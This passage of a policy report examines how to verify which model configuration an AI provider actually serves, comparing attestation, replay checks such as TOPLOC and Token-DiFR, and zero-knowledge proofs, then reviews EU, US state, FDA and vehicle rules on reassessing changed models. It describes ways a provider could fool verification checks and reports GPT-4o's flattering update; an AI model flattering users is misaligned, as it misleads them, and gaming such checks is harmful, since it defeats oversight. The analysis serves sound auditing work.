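The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, rounded to 4 bits, on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. These had no GPU, so the system generated only 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 for the 16-bit model on an ordinary GPU server. Generating 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the TEE, $2.61 on the same number of ordinary processor cores and $0.12 on the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues report overheads of 2.2 times relative to an ordinary processor and 21.7 times relative to a GPU, but the second figure compares the ordinary processor with the GPU. By their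 prices, the TEE cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. They expect that GPUs with built-in TEEs could reduce the overhead to about five times.

Schnabl and colleagues also propose that a developer could have a converted model audited in a TEE and deploy the original, with a signed link between the two digests. They argue that the audit would then be a valid approximation for the original. But the signed link proves only where the converted weights came from, and the two models may not perform equally well. In their own tests on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, the 4-bit model scored 51.4% in the TEE and the 16-bit model scored 58.9% on the GPU. Chance and a difference in context size may explain some of the gap, but the 4-bit model scored at least six points lower in all three setups they tried.

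The biggest weakness of attestation is that the verifier has to trust the manufacturer, which for this prototype means Amazon. Researchers have also found several ways to attack TEEs, including side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from traces such as timing or memory use. A provider that wanted to cheat would have physical access to the machines and plenty of time to attack them.

According to Song, attestation also requires particular GPUs and doesn't extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips. If that is right, Anthropic could use it for only part of Claude's traffic.

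### Replaying a sample of answers

An auditor who has the model's weights, the settings and the complete input, including any hidden system prompt, can recompute some of the provider's answers. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that recomputing an answer is often three to five times as fast as generating it. The auditor already has the whole text and can process all the tokens together.

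If inference is deterministic and the setup is identical, the auditor could require an exact match. Otherwise, the auditor has to accept small rounding differences while still detecting real changes.

One method, TOPLOC, compares numbers from inside the model. While generating an answer, the provider saves the 128 largest values from the model's final hidden layer, the last set of internal numbers before the token scores. It sends a short, compressed record of these values with the answer. The auditor runs the text through the model and checks whether the resulting values are close enough to the recorded ones. Karvonen and colleagues estimate that such records take 5 to 20 bytes per token.

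*INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes TOPLOC in real use. The project trained a model on answers generated by untrusted computers, rewarding valid batches of answers and penalising invalid ones. Checking was up to 100 times faster than generating, and checking only a random sample could save more time. Since the computers' owners couldn't know which batches would be checked, they had a reason to be honest about all of them.

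Sources disagree about how small a change TOPLOC can detect. *From Models to Services* (2026), a review of security methods for hosted models, says it can detect changes to the model, the prompt or the numerical precision. Karvonen and colleagues, who propose a rival method, write that TOPLOC's single threshold for all models fails to detect minor deviations such as quantization. TOPLOC is probably good at detecting a swapped model, but it may miss one that has only been slightly compressed.

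TOPLOC also has a loophole. A provider could write the answer with a cheap model, then run the finished text through the expensive one to produce a genuine record. At the usual speeds, this second step would take only a fifth to a third as long as generating the answer with the expensive model.

Token-DiFR, the method that Karvonen and colleagues propose, avoids this by checking the choice of each token. Most software that generates text adds a random number g to each token's score z, scaled by the temperature T, and picks the token with the highest total:

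total_i = z_i + T × g_i

An auditor who knows the seed behind the random numbers can calculate the same totals. Suppose the temperature is 1 and the auditor gets totals of 2.3 for "Queens", 2.2 for "New" and −1.5 for "Boston". The auditor would have picked "Queens", which has the highest total. If the provider's answer has "New" instead, the gap is only 0.1, which a rounding difference could explain. Rounding is very unlikely to explain the gap of 3.8 if the answer has "Boston". The auditor averages the gaps over many tokens and compares that average with those from honest servers.

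In the experiments, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly when the provider was honest. Token-DiFR detected 4-bit quantization almost perfectly (an AUC above 0.999) from 300 tokens of output. With Llama 3.1 8B, it also detected a wrong seed, a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0, and lower precision in the stored results that the model reuses for attention, all within a few thousand tokens.

The small temperature change was harder to detect with a larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, when the honest servers used two types of Nvidia chip, because the honest results varied more. A provider that uses many kinds of hardware can therefore cheat more easily, unless the auditor has the same hardware and knows which chip produced each answer.

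Token-DiFR requires no extra computing from the provider, but the provider does have to disclose the seed. The provider also shouldn't be free to choose the seed, since it could then try many and keep the answer it liked best. No seed is needed at temperature zero, so anyone can already use the method on open models. Karvonen and colleagues tried it on several companies' endpoints for Llama 3.1 8B. The large closed providers have been moving away from offering these settings. OpenAI has deprecated its seed setting, and Anthropic's newest models reject a temperature of zero.

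An auditor needs to replay only a small sample of answers. If a provider used a cheaper model for 5% of its answers, a random sample of 90 would have about a 99% chance (1 − 0.95⁹⁰) of including at least one of them. To keep the provider from preparing for the check, the auditor could send prompts from ordinary customer accounts and reveal later which answers to replay. The public would still have to trust the auditor.

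### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, writes the statement for a language model as:

y = F(W, x, r)

Here y is the answer, W the weights, x the prompt and r the random seed. The provider publishes a commitment to W once and attaches a proof to each answer. The verifier needs only the commitment, the prompt, the seed, the answer and the proof. The verifier doesn't have to trust a chip manufacturer or an auditor, as long as the cryptography is sound and the verifier's software works.

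A huge calculation can be checked without repeating it, as an old test for matrix multiplication shows. Multiplying two matrices A and B, each with 1,000 rows and columns, takes a billion multiplications by the ordinary method. If someone claims that the product is C, the verifier can pick a random list of numbers r and check whether A(Br) = Cr. That takes only three million multiplications, and a wrong C will almost certainly fail if the numbers in r come from a large enough range. Modern proof systems use similar random checks for the whole model, along with cryptography that keeps the weights hidden.

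Producing the proof is the slow part. zkLLM, a 2024 system, took up to 15 minutes per proof for a model with 13 billion parameters. Karvonen and colleagues cite an estimate that proving a 2,000-token answer this way would take about 18 days. That estimate assumes a separate proof for every token, whereas newer systems prove many tokens together after the text is finished.

Proofs had become much faster by November 2026. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, a prototype that the company built with researchers at several other institutions. They tested it on Meta's open model Llama 4 Maverick, not on Claude. In the same month, Solberg published Sable, which proves more about each answer but does not hide the weights:

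| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion active per token | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion parameters |
| Longest text proved | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Proving speed on one GPU | About 110 tokens per second | About 44 tokens per second |
| Computing compared with ordinary generation | 72 to 94 times | 41 to 50 times |
| Size of a proof | 19 MB for 1,024 tokens | 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
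| Time to check on one processor core | About 21 seconds | About 19 seconds |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |
| Checks random sampling | No | Yes |

The two overhead figures aren't strictly comparable. FlashProve's overhead is relative to standard vLLM software (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*), while Solberg compares Sable with a special server that he wrote for the same calculation.

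*Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports that FlashProve reaches about 110 tokens per second when it proves 24 requests together, which takes nearly four minutes. Proving a single request takes about a minute. The provider also needs about 39 minutes to commit to the weights, but one commitment covers roughly 16 million requests. Proving every answer would take far too much computing for a large service, but proving one in a thousand would add only about 7% to its computing.

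According to Solberg, FlashProve's default proof checks only one token, the most likely next token after the text so far. An optional setting checks every token in a reply, but by a looser standard. If a provider cuts a reply short, the proof still passes as a proof of the shorter reply. A Sable proof covers the whole answer, including where it stops and how the seed determined each token.

Both systems also prove the output of an integer version of the model, which is not quite the same as the original, because cryptographic proofs don't work well with ordinary rounded arithmetic. The most likely token in FlashProve's integer version differed from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. With Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B, it differed at 13.7%. Sable's integer versions of two newer Qwen models scored up to 1.6 points lower on MMLU and 1.7 on GSM8K.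 A provider that wanted exact proofs would have to serve the integer version, and evaluators should test that version too.

Software errors are another risk. FlashProve's developers used the proof-checking language Lean to verify the protocol and to write one of its two verifiers. But Pogorelec reports that they don't guarantee that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code match.

Song's *FlashProve-Next*, a separate project despite its name, tries to prove answers from the ordinary model. The provider commits to the weights, number formats, hidden prompts and sampling rule, so a system prompt changed without notice would no longer match the commitment. The proof covers a random sample of the calculation and allows for small rounding differences.

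Under the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation and still pass the sampled checks, because Song designed the defaults to catch cruder cheating, such as using a different model for the whole answer. If at least half of one category of computation is wrong, 105 random checks will miss it with a probability of at most 1 in 2¹⁰⁵. The probability has to be that small because a dishonest provider could retry until it got a lucky sample, and Song allows for 2⁶⁴ attempts. There are three categories, so a proof needs 315 checks in total. Lowering the limit from one half to one tenth raises the total to 2,073 checks, which is about 6.6 times as much work.

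The method is also far from ready for large models. One proof for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds on a GPU, and Song has not finished showing that this version hides everything it should. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) have also proposed replacing full proofs with checks on a sample, which may become the usual compromise.

### What each method leaves to trust

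| Method | What the provider commits to | Whom the verifier must trust | Cost | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digest | The weight file | The provider | Very low | That the file produced any answer |
| Signed receipt | The text of the answer and the model's name | The provider | Very low | That the named model ran |
| Attestation | The software and weights in the TEE | The chip manufacturer and whoever reviewed the software | 2.2 times an ordinary processor in one prototype | Anything that happens outside the TEE |
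| TOPLOC | The weights and a record of internal values | The auditor | 5 to 20 bytes per token, plus the replays | That the model wrote the text |
| Token-DiFR | The weights and the seed | The auditor | Only the replays | Changes small enough to look like rounding |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The weights | Nobody, if the cryptography and software are sound | 72 to 94 times ordinary generation for FlashProve | That the integer version performs as well as the original |

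A proof about the weights covers only part of the configuration. The three changes that made Claude Code worse in 2026 didn't change the weights, so such a proof would have passed throughout. It probably couldn't distinguish Claude Fable 5.2 from Mythos 5.2 either. A provider can include more in the commitment, but even Song's unusually broad version excludes external classifiers. A regulator would have to decide which parts of the configuration matter and require the provider to commit to those.

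### Trade secrets

These methods can expose valuable secrets. Replay, for example, requires giving the auditor the weights, the system prompt and any hidden reasoning. Each extra copy of the weights also increases the risk of theft. Replaying users' conversations raises a privacy problem too, but an auditor can avoid it by replaying only answers to the auditor's own prompts.

One reply is to run the auditor's replay program in a trusted execution environment (TEE), next to the encrypted weights, and release only a verdict, much as Schnabl and colleagues' system releases only a score. This also keeps the auditor's test questions from the developer, who could otherwise train on them and make them much less useful. But it relies on the TEE being secure. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running an audit on several manufacturers' hardware so that people can choose which one to trust, but acknowledge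 that a break in any one of the TEEs could then leak everything.

The auditor could also work on the provider's premises. The weights would stay in the building, and the auditor would bring a replay program and leave with only the digests and results. The provider would control the room and probably the machine, so the auditor would need to inspect the setup and keep secret which answers to replay until the last moment. This takes more staff time than an automatic check, but it needs no special chips and works with the model that customers use.

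Zero-knowledge proofs are designed partly to hide the weights, so they should be the best answer to the objection, but some can still leak information. Each of Sable's proofs reveals a little about the weights. Solberg calculates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal them completely, so he recommends the system only for open models. Song identifies a subtler leak. If rounding sometimes prevents an honest provider from producing a proof, each failure depends on hidden numbers inside the model, and someone who sends enough queries can learn about those numbers from the pattern of failures.

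Replay on the provider's premises looks like the most practical choice for a regulator checking a large closed model in late 2026. It requires trust in the auditor, which is reasonable if the regulator employs or appoints them. Zero-knowledge proofs would be much more useful where the parties can't agree on an auditor, as might happen if rival governments wanted to verify limits on each other's AI development. Anthropic lists compliance with requirements to pace AI development as one possible use for its work.

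## When a changed model must be assessed again

When a model changes, someone has to decide whether its old test results still apply. As of December 2026, the law mostly leaves that decision to the developer. Under the EU's rules, reassessment depends on whether the change weakens the developer's own case that the model is safe enough. In three American states, it depends on whether the developer has "substantially modified" the model, a phrase that none of their laws defines.

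### One model for life in the European Union

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. These duties apply to a model, but the Act doesn't say when a changed model becomes a new one. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) define a model very broadly. A model begins with its large pre-training run and remains "the same model along its entire lifecycle", whatever the provider later does to it, before or after release.

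By this definition, all versions of GPT-4o from the same pre-training run were one model, and Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same model as each other. DeepSeek's V4 Flash of July 2026 was the same model as its April preview, despite new post-training and far higher scores. V4.1 Flash has a new architecture and presumably had its own pre-training run, so it would be a new model, even though DeepSeek served it under the old name.

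A changed model may need a new assessment even if it legally counts as the same model. Under the guidelines, providers should assess systemic risk throughout a model's life, with more thorough assessments at regular intervals and before key decisions. Providers also have to keep their documentation up to date.

The European Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on August 2, 2026, but according to its *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, models already on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply. If an updated model counts as the same model under the broad definition, an old one could presumably receive new post-training in 2026 and keep the 2027 deadline.

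The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, so providers have good reason to follow them.

A company that modifies somebody else's model becomes a provider itself only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. For a model trained with 6 × 10²⁵ operations, the modification would have to use more than 2 × 10²⁵, twice the amount at which the Act presumes systemic risk. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the law firm Freshfields explains, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) notes that the threshold never applies to the original provider.

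Compute is easy to count but a poor measure of how much a model's behaviour has changed. Someone can use a tiny fraction of an open model's original compute to train it to stop refusing dangerous requests. A host that rounds the weights to 8 bits does hardly any training. Neither would become a provider under the one-third test, although a safety result for the original weights might be badly wrong for the retrained model and slightly wrong for the rounded one.

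### When the EU's code requires a new assessment

The practical detail is in the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which providers can sign to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, but Meta refused. The chapter applies to models, but according to its preamble, an assessment should also consider the software around the model and the computing power available when it answers.

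Signatories run light evaluations, such as automated tests, at trigger points they choose. A trigger might be a date, an amount of training or wider user access. In the full process, they identify the systemic risks, analyse each one, decide whether it is acceptable and add protections if it isn't. They do this before the model goes on the market and again whenever the conditions in Measure 7.6 of the code apply.

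Under Measure 7.6, a provider must update its model report, the document in which it explains to the EU's AI Office why a release is justified, if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined that justification. Examples include further post-training, new tools and more computing power per answer, if they materially change what the model can do or tends to do. A serious incident or evidence that the original evaluations were inaccurate can also count. When the provider makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. It can reuse any parts of the old assessment that are still appropriate.

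The code also requires providers to update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months. A provider can skip an update if the model hasn't changed, if a more capable one will replace it within a month, or if it counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model.

To claim that a model is similarly safe, the provider compares it with one that has normally been through the full process. The new model must raise no materially different risk scenarios. It must score no higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks, except by a negligible margin or through minor gains that don't materially add to the risk. It must also have no known differences in design, behaviour or safeguards that could foreseeably make it more dangerous.

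A provider whose claim succeeds doesn't have to bring in independent external evaluators. It also doesn't have to publish summaries of its safety framework and model report, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. This saves a lot of work for a provider that updates its models every few weeks.

The benchmark condition is a one-sided equivalence margin, so a weaker model always passes. This makes sense for a test of hacking skill, but behaviour is harder to assess this way because a model can become more deceptive or flattering while its benchmark scores stay flat. The condition about known differences should cover such cases, but a provider won't know about a difference it hasn't tested for.

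### "Substantially modified" in three American states

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, defines frontier models as those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk.

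These large developers must also publish a safety framework that describes how they decide when a model is "substantially modified enough" to need a report. In effect, each company writes its own definition. Smaller frontier developers have to report on substantially modified models too, but they don't need a framework, so they don't have to publish a definition.

California already had a definition of "substantial modification" that it could have used. The official summary of SB 53, the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, mentions a separate state law on disclosing training data, which applies again after each substantial modification of a generative AI service. Under that law, a substantial modification is any update that materially changes how the service functions or performs, including through fine-tuning. A rewritten system prompt could easily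 qualify, but the developer would only have to publish information about its training data, which a new prompt doesn't affect.

New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027. The governor signed the final amendments on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies California's trigger almost word for word and, like California's law, requires large developers to explain how they apply it. It also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services and includes a section on rulemaking, so New York may be able to define the trigger later.

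The RAISE Act separately requires large developers to file a disclosure statement and renew it after any "material change". The statement covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, so a developer that replaced its flagship model would not need to update it.

Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also takes effect on January 1, 2027, and has the same trigger, but it doesn't require a safety framework until January 1, 2028. For a year, Illinois will require reports on substantially modified models without requiring anyone to explain what counts as a substantial modification. Large developers will probably use the framework they wrote for California.

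From 2028, large developers in Illinois must also pay for an independent audit every year. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* calls these the first mandatory third-party safety audits of frontier models, but the auditor only has to check whether the company complied with the law and doesn't have to test the model. The audit could still be a useful check on updates, because the auditor gets all the materials reasonably necessary. It could compare a year's changes with the company's own definition and ask why none of them led to a report, though this could happen as late as a year after the change.

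### Changes that leave the weights alone

None of the state laws specifies whether a model with a new system prompt is "substantially modified". Under these laws, a model's training compute includes compute used for "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications", which suggests that the legislators were thinking about changes to the weights. A company could still choose a wider definition in its framework.

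The EU's code is broader. According to GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, signatories must describe in the model report how they intend the model to operate, including its system prompt. A new prompt therefore makes part of the report out of date, but a full reassessment is due only if the prompt materially weakens the safety case.

| What changes | EU code of practice | California, New York and Illinois |
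|---|---|---|
| Weights, after more post-training | New assessment if the change materially weakens the safety case | New report if the developer considers the model substantially modified |
| System prompt | Same test, and the prompt in the model report goes out of date | Probably nothing |
| Safeguards | Same test, so weakening them can count and strengthening them normally doesn't | Probably no new report, though removing one could break the developer's framework |
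| Harness | Same test, with new tools given as an example | Probably nothing |
| Serving stack | Same test, with more computing power per answer given as an example | Probably nothing |
| Anything changed by an outside host | Usually nothing, unless it uses over a third of the original training compute | Nothing, if the host develops no frontier models |

The last row matters a good deal for open models. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that companies that only host or build on other developers' models are not frontier developers under New York's law. A host's faulty template or coarse rounding can lower a model's test score more than many new versions do, and none of these rules would normally require the host to report it.

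A developer that removed a safeguard might have other legal problems. The state laws forbid materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, and large developers must comply with their own frameworks. If a developer promised in its framework that classifiers would screen biology questions, switching off the classifiers would break that promise, whether or not the model counted as modified.

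### Medical software and planned changes

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has dealt with a similar problem with medical devices. A manufacturer normally has to make a new submission if a change could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Software that learns from data might need retraining several times a year, and making a submission for each version would be slow. In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to approve a predetermined change control plan. The FDA finalised its guidance on such plans for AI software two years later.

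The manufacturer submits the plan along with the device. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer expects to make and sets out a protocol for each one, covering the data, the retraining, the tests with their pass marks, and how the update will reach users. It also includes an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, individually and together. If the FDA authorises the device with the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission, provided it follows the protocol.

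Suppose a program detects bleeding in brain scans, and its plan allows retraining on images from new brands of scanner. The protocol requires the retrained program to find at least 90% of bleeds in a fixed set of scans and to raise false alarms on no more than 10% of healthy ones. The manufacturer can release a version that finds 92% of bleeds and raises false alarms on 8% of healthy scans, but not one that finds only 89% of bleeds. If the manufacturer also wants the program to detect tumours, it must make a new submission, because a plan has to keep the device within its intended use.

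That last condition is hard to apply to general-purpose models. They have no single intended use, so nobody can list the tasks on which an update must not get worse. Radiologists can usually establish whether a scan shows a bleed, but people disagree about whether an answer is too flattering. Many chatbot users also write inputs meant to defeat the software, whereas brain scans aren't made for that purpose.

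The FDA's plan appeals to manufacturers because it spares them a new submission. But no regulator in the EU or the three states has to approve a general-purpose model before release, so developers have little to gain from having updates approved in advance. A similar plan for these models would need to be backed by a stronger duty to reassess them.

### Software numbers for cars

UN Regulation 156, in force since 2021, governs software updates in vehicles. It applies in the EU, Japan and other places where an authority must approve a type of vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it. The manufacturer must run a management system that records every software version, checks whether an update affects anything the authority approved, and identifies which vehicles will receive it.

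The regulation also introduced an identification number called the RXSWIN. The X stands for the number of another UN regulation, so R79SWIN covers the software relevant to Regulation 79, on steering. An inspector can read the number through the car's standard diagnostic port. If the car doesn't store the number, the manufacturer can declare the software versions to the authority instead.

The manufacturer only has to change the R79SWIN when a modification to approval-relevant software is large enough to need an extension of the approval or a new one. Two cars with the same number may therefore run slightly different steering software. To identify the exact software, the manufacturer keeps a register of the versions each number covers, with data such as checksums for verifying them.

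The checksum identifies the exact software, while the RXSWIN identifies the approval that covers it. This separation is useful because AI developers' version names tend to mix the two up. A model could similarly have one number for its cybersecurity assessment and another for biology. Anthropic's 25-word limit in Claude Code would then have changed the exact configuration, but probably neither number.

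The comparison with cars doesn't hold for a model's weights. A car has many separate control units, so an update to the radio should not affect the steering. Fine-tuning a language model on one subject can change its answers on others, which is why Gao and colleagues could use prompts from Wikipedia to detect that a model had been fine-tuned on code. After a change to the weights, a developer couldn't assume that the earlier biology result still applied. The approach used for cars suits prompts, classifiers and harnesses better, because these are separate pieces of software.

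A car also carries its software, so an inspector can examine the car that someone drives. With a hosted model, the provider reports the number. Two requests a second apart may go to different configurations, so the provider would have to send the number with each answer. A regulator who didn't trust the provider would also want one of the proofs described earlier.

### The GPT-4o update under each set of rules

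None of the AI rules applied when OpenAI released its sycophantic update to GPT-4o in April 2025, and they probably wouldn't have stopped it even if they had applied.

Under the EU guidelines, the update was a new stage in the same model's lifecycle. The code would have required a full assessment before release only if OpenAI had reasonable grounds to think the update materially weakened its safety case. OpenAI expected only a subtle effect, and its evaluations and A/B test gave it no reason to think otherwise. A strict regulator might have counted the expert testers' unease as reasonable grounds, but OpenAI could have replied that none of them had identified a systemic risk.

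It isn't clear that flattery is a systemic risk. The code's list of systemic risks includes harmful manipulation, which it describes as strategic distortion of people's beliefs or behaviour. But GPT-4o's flattery was an accident of training. The Act's general definition of systemic risk fits better because it mentions negative effects on public health. Complaints after the release might have given OpenAI grounds to update its model report, but the company restored the old version within days, probably before an update would have been due.

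The state laws might not have covered GPT-4o. OpenAI hasn't published the model's training compute, but Epoch AI estimated about 2 × 10²⁵ operations for the original GPT-4, a fifth of the states' threshold. The laws could cover a similar update to one of today's largest models if the developer classed it as a substantial modification under its own framework, but a developer that expected a subtle effect probably wouldn't.

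Even a report would have helped little. It could have appeared on the day of the release, and the required summaries concern catastrophic risk, which the laws define as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve weapons, certain serious crimes or a model escaping control. GPT-4o's flattery harmed people separately, in private conversations. It wouldn't have counted as a critical safety incident either, so New York's law wouldn't have required OpenAI to report it within 72 hours.

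An FDA-style plan might have worked better because it covers how a model is changed as well as the result. The update would have needed a new review if OpenAI's plan had listed the permitted reward signals and left out users' ratings, but not if the plan had allowed any post-training that passed OpenAI's usual tests.

Under Regulation 156, OpenAI's update would not have changed the approval number, because no approved characteristic covered flattery. But the regulation also requires manufacturers to tell a vehicle's user, before an over-the-air update, what the update is for and how it changes the vehicle's functions. OpenAI's unannounced update would have broken a similar rule. Had OpenAI followed one, users and testers would at least have known when to start looking for differences.

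Most of these rules make reassessment depend on whether the developer expects a change to matter, and with GPT-4o that expectation was wrong. A rule requiring a fixed set of tests after every change to the weights would avoid this problem only if one of the tests measured the behavior that changed.

### Frozen versions and fast repairs

A regulator could go further and require developers to freeze a model after it is assessed. The test results would then stay valid, researchers could repeat old experiments, and companies that build on the model would not face unexpected changes. But a frozen model keeps its weaknesses, and given UK AISI's experience with GPT-5.6 Sol, a developer has to expect new jailbreaks after release.

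Suppose attackers try a new jailbreak 1,000 times a day and it works 10% of the time. About 100 attempts succeed if the developer can block it after one day, compared with about 2,100 if the developer must first complete a three-week reassessment.

A rule requiring a full assessment before every change would also have prolonged the GPT-4o incident, because the flattering model would have stayed in place while OpenAI tested its emergency system prompt.

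But hurried repairs have their own risks. The length limits in Claude Code passed weeks of internal testing and still made the model worse. A classifier that blocks more attacks usually also blocks more harmless requests, and a developer under pressure may not measure how many.

None of the current AI rules would delay a repair much. Strengthening a safeguard doesn't normally weaken the safety case, so the EU's code wouldn't require a full assessment first, and the state laws let developers publish a report along with the change. The argument is about how much stricter the rules could become before they significantly delayed repairs.

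One option is to freeze the weights and let the developer repair everything around them. Anthropic's promise about model identifiers already works roughly this way, since it covers the weights but not the classifiers. A test of the unprotected weights then remains valid for years, while a test of the safeguards goes out of date whenever the developer improves them. But the developer can't properly repair a fault in the frozen weights, such as GPT-4o's flattery. A new prompt could only reduce the harm until the developer restored the old weights.

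### Approving kinds of change in advance

The middle position is to agree beforehand which changes a developer can make freely, which need a short set of tests, and which need a full assessment. The AI Act already does something similar for high-risk AI systems, a separate category that includes software for selecting job applicants. If such a system keeps learning after release, changes that its provider planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial modifications.

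A developer should be able to return to a configuration that has already passed without a new assessment, provided it can show that the configuration is the same and no new weakness has come to light. Developers could release urgent safeguard repairs immediately and test them within a few days. Under a related FDA exception, a manufacturer generally doesn't need a new submission for a software change that strengthens cybersecurity and has no other effect on the device. Most changes to a chatbot's safeguards do have other effects, so the later tests would have to include harmless requests.

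Ordinary post-training could go ahead if it used methods listed in the plan and the result stayed within agreed equivalence margins. The developer should have to show that any decline is smaller than the margin. Failing to find a decline isn't enough, because a very small test will rarely find one.

For example, suppose the old version gives unacceptable answers to 5% of test prompts and the new one to 5.5%, and the plan allows a rise of two percentage points. With 500 prompts for each version, the allowance for chance is 2.3 points at the usual 95% confidence level. The update fails because the true rise could be as much as 2.8 points. With 2,000 prompts each, the allowance is about 1.2 points, so the rise is probably no more than 1.7 and the update passes. This rule gives developers a reason to run larger tests.

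Small declines can also add up. If ten updates each made a model one point worse, they would all pass a two-point limit, but the model would end up ten points worse. Each new version should therefore be compared with the last one that had a full assessment, as well as with its immediate predecessor. US medical device law has a similar protection. A manufacturer seeking clearance by comparing its product with an existing device must use the version of that device from before any changes made under a plan.

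A model would still need a full assessment after new training signals, new kinds of tools or large gains in capability. People could disagree about which changes fall into these categories, and developers would have an incentive to describe large changes as routine. An outside reviewer would therefore have to check a sample of the changes as well as the developer's labels.

Developers could start publishing change plans without new legislation. The EU's code already calls on them to define trigger points in their frameworks, and the state laws call on large developers to explain when a model is substantially modified. A company could use one published plan to do both, and from 2028 Illinois's auditors could check whether the company had kept to it. The weakness is that the company would set its own margins, which a regulator would probably want to change after seeing a few plans.

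A plan also can't include a test that nobody has thought of. A gradual release would limit the damage from problems the planned tests miss, if the developer watched closely for complaints and could switch back quickly. But it can still miss problems, as OpenAI's A/B test of the flattering version of GPT-4o did.

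## What a test record for a deployed model must contain

Laboratories that test physical products have long had rules for linking a result to the item tested. ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories, requires a report to include "a description, unambiguous identification, and, when necessary, the condition of the item". *Reporting Results* (2024), a presentation by the accreditation body PJLA, quotes this wording and gives a truck scale as an example of an item. The laboratory must also date the test and the report separately, and state that the results relate only to the items tested.

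A report needs that last statement even if it gives the product's serial number. European Accreditation's *Question on Reporting* describes a laboratory that left the statement out because the serial number already identified the sample. European Accreditation answered that all test reports need it. The serial number shows which item the laboratory tested, and the statement warns readers that the result may not hold for the next one produced. NIST's (2018) checklist for these reports also recommends stating that anyone who wants to reproduce only part of the report needs the laboratory's written approval. Results for AI models usually circulate as a single number beside the model's name.

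Laboratories often face pressure to apply a result to products they haven't tested. In *The Pressures of Similarity*, written for the accreditation body A2LA, Bankov (2026) says that some customers ask laboratories to list several model numbers on the report for one tested sample, on the grounds that the products differ only in labelling, region or firmware. Bankov explains that accreditation doesn't authorise a laboratory to decide whether a result applies to other products. AI testers would likewise do well to report what one configuration did and let someone else decide, on further evidence, whether the result also holds for what customers use.

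Unlike someone testing a truck scale, the tester of a hosted model never has the model itself in front of them, so they have to identify it from records, many of which the provider holds.

### Versions in current guidance

*Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises outside evaluators to record the model version, the provider, the exact version of the test code and all relevant settings, and to keep full logs. It also advises them to document whether safeguards are on or off, and any known details of how the provider serves the model. The Network has ten members, including the US, the UK and the EU. Its document builds on AI 800-2, NIST's voluntary draft guide to choosing, running and reporting automated benchmark evaluations.

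The International Network also warns that quantization, software bugs or a faulty chat template may degrade the model a provider serves. It suggests running a few tasks first, comparing the results with published scores and investigating any large discrepancy. This is the closest the guide comes to recording the condition of the item tested. The comparison works poorly for a new model, since the only published scores may be the developer's own, from a different harness.

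The guide leaves the interpretation of results out of scope, so a tester who follows it will know what they tested in June but will have no rule for deciding whether the result still holds in September. Some official results may identify the model even less precisely. NIST (2026) plans to display results from its AI Technology Evaluation with the dataset, task, metric, scores, uncertainty and the model "identified by name". If that name is an alias, readers will also need the date.

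Proposals for auditing AI companies go further. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit can justify:

| Level | Duration and estimated cost | What auditors do about versions |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months, $300,000 to $600,000 | Test several checkpoints through an API and largely accept the company's statements |
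| AAL-2 | Months, $1 million or more | Check that the model they examine is the one customers get |
| AAL-3 | Several years, several million dollars a year | Monitor continuously for changes, which automatically downgrade the certificate |
| AAL-4 | Continuous, several million dollars a year | Verify identity with hardware attestation and tamper-evident logs |

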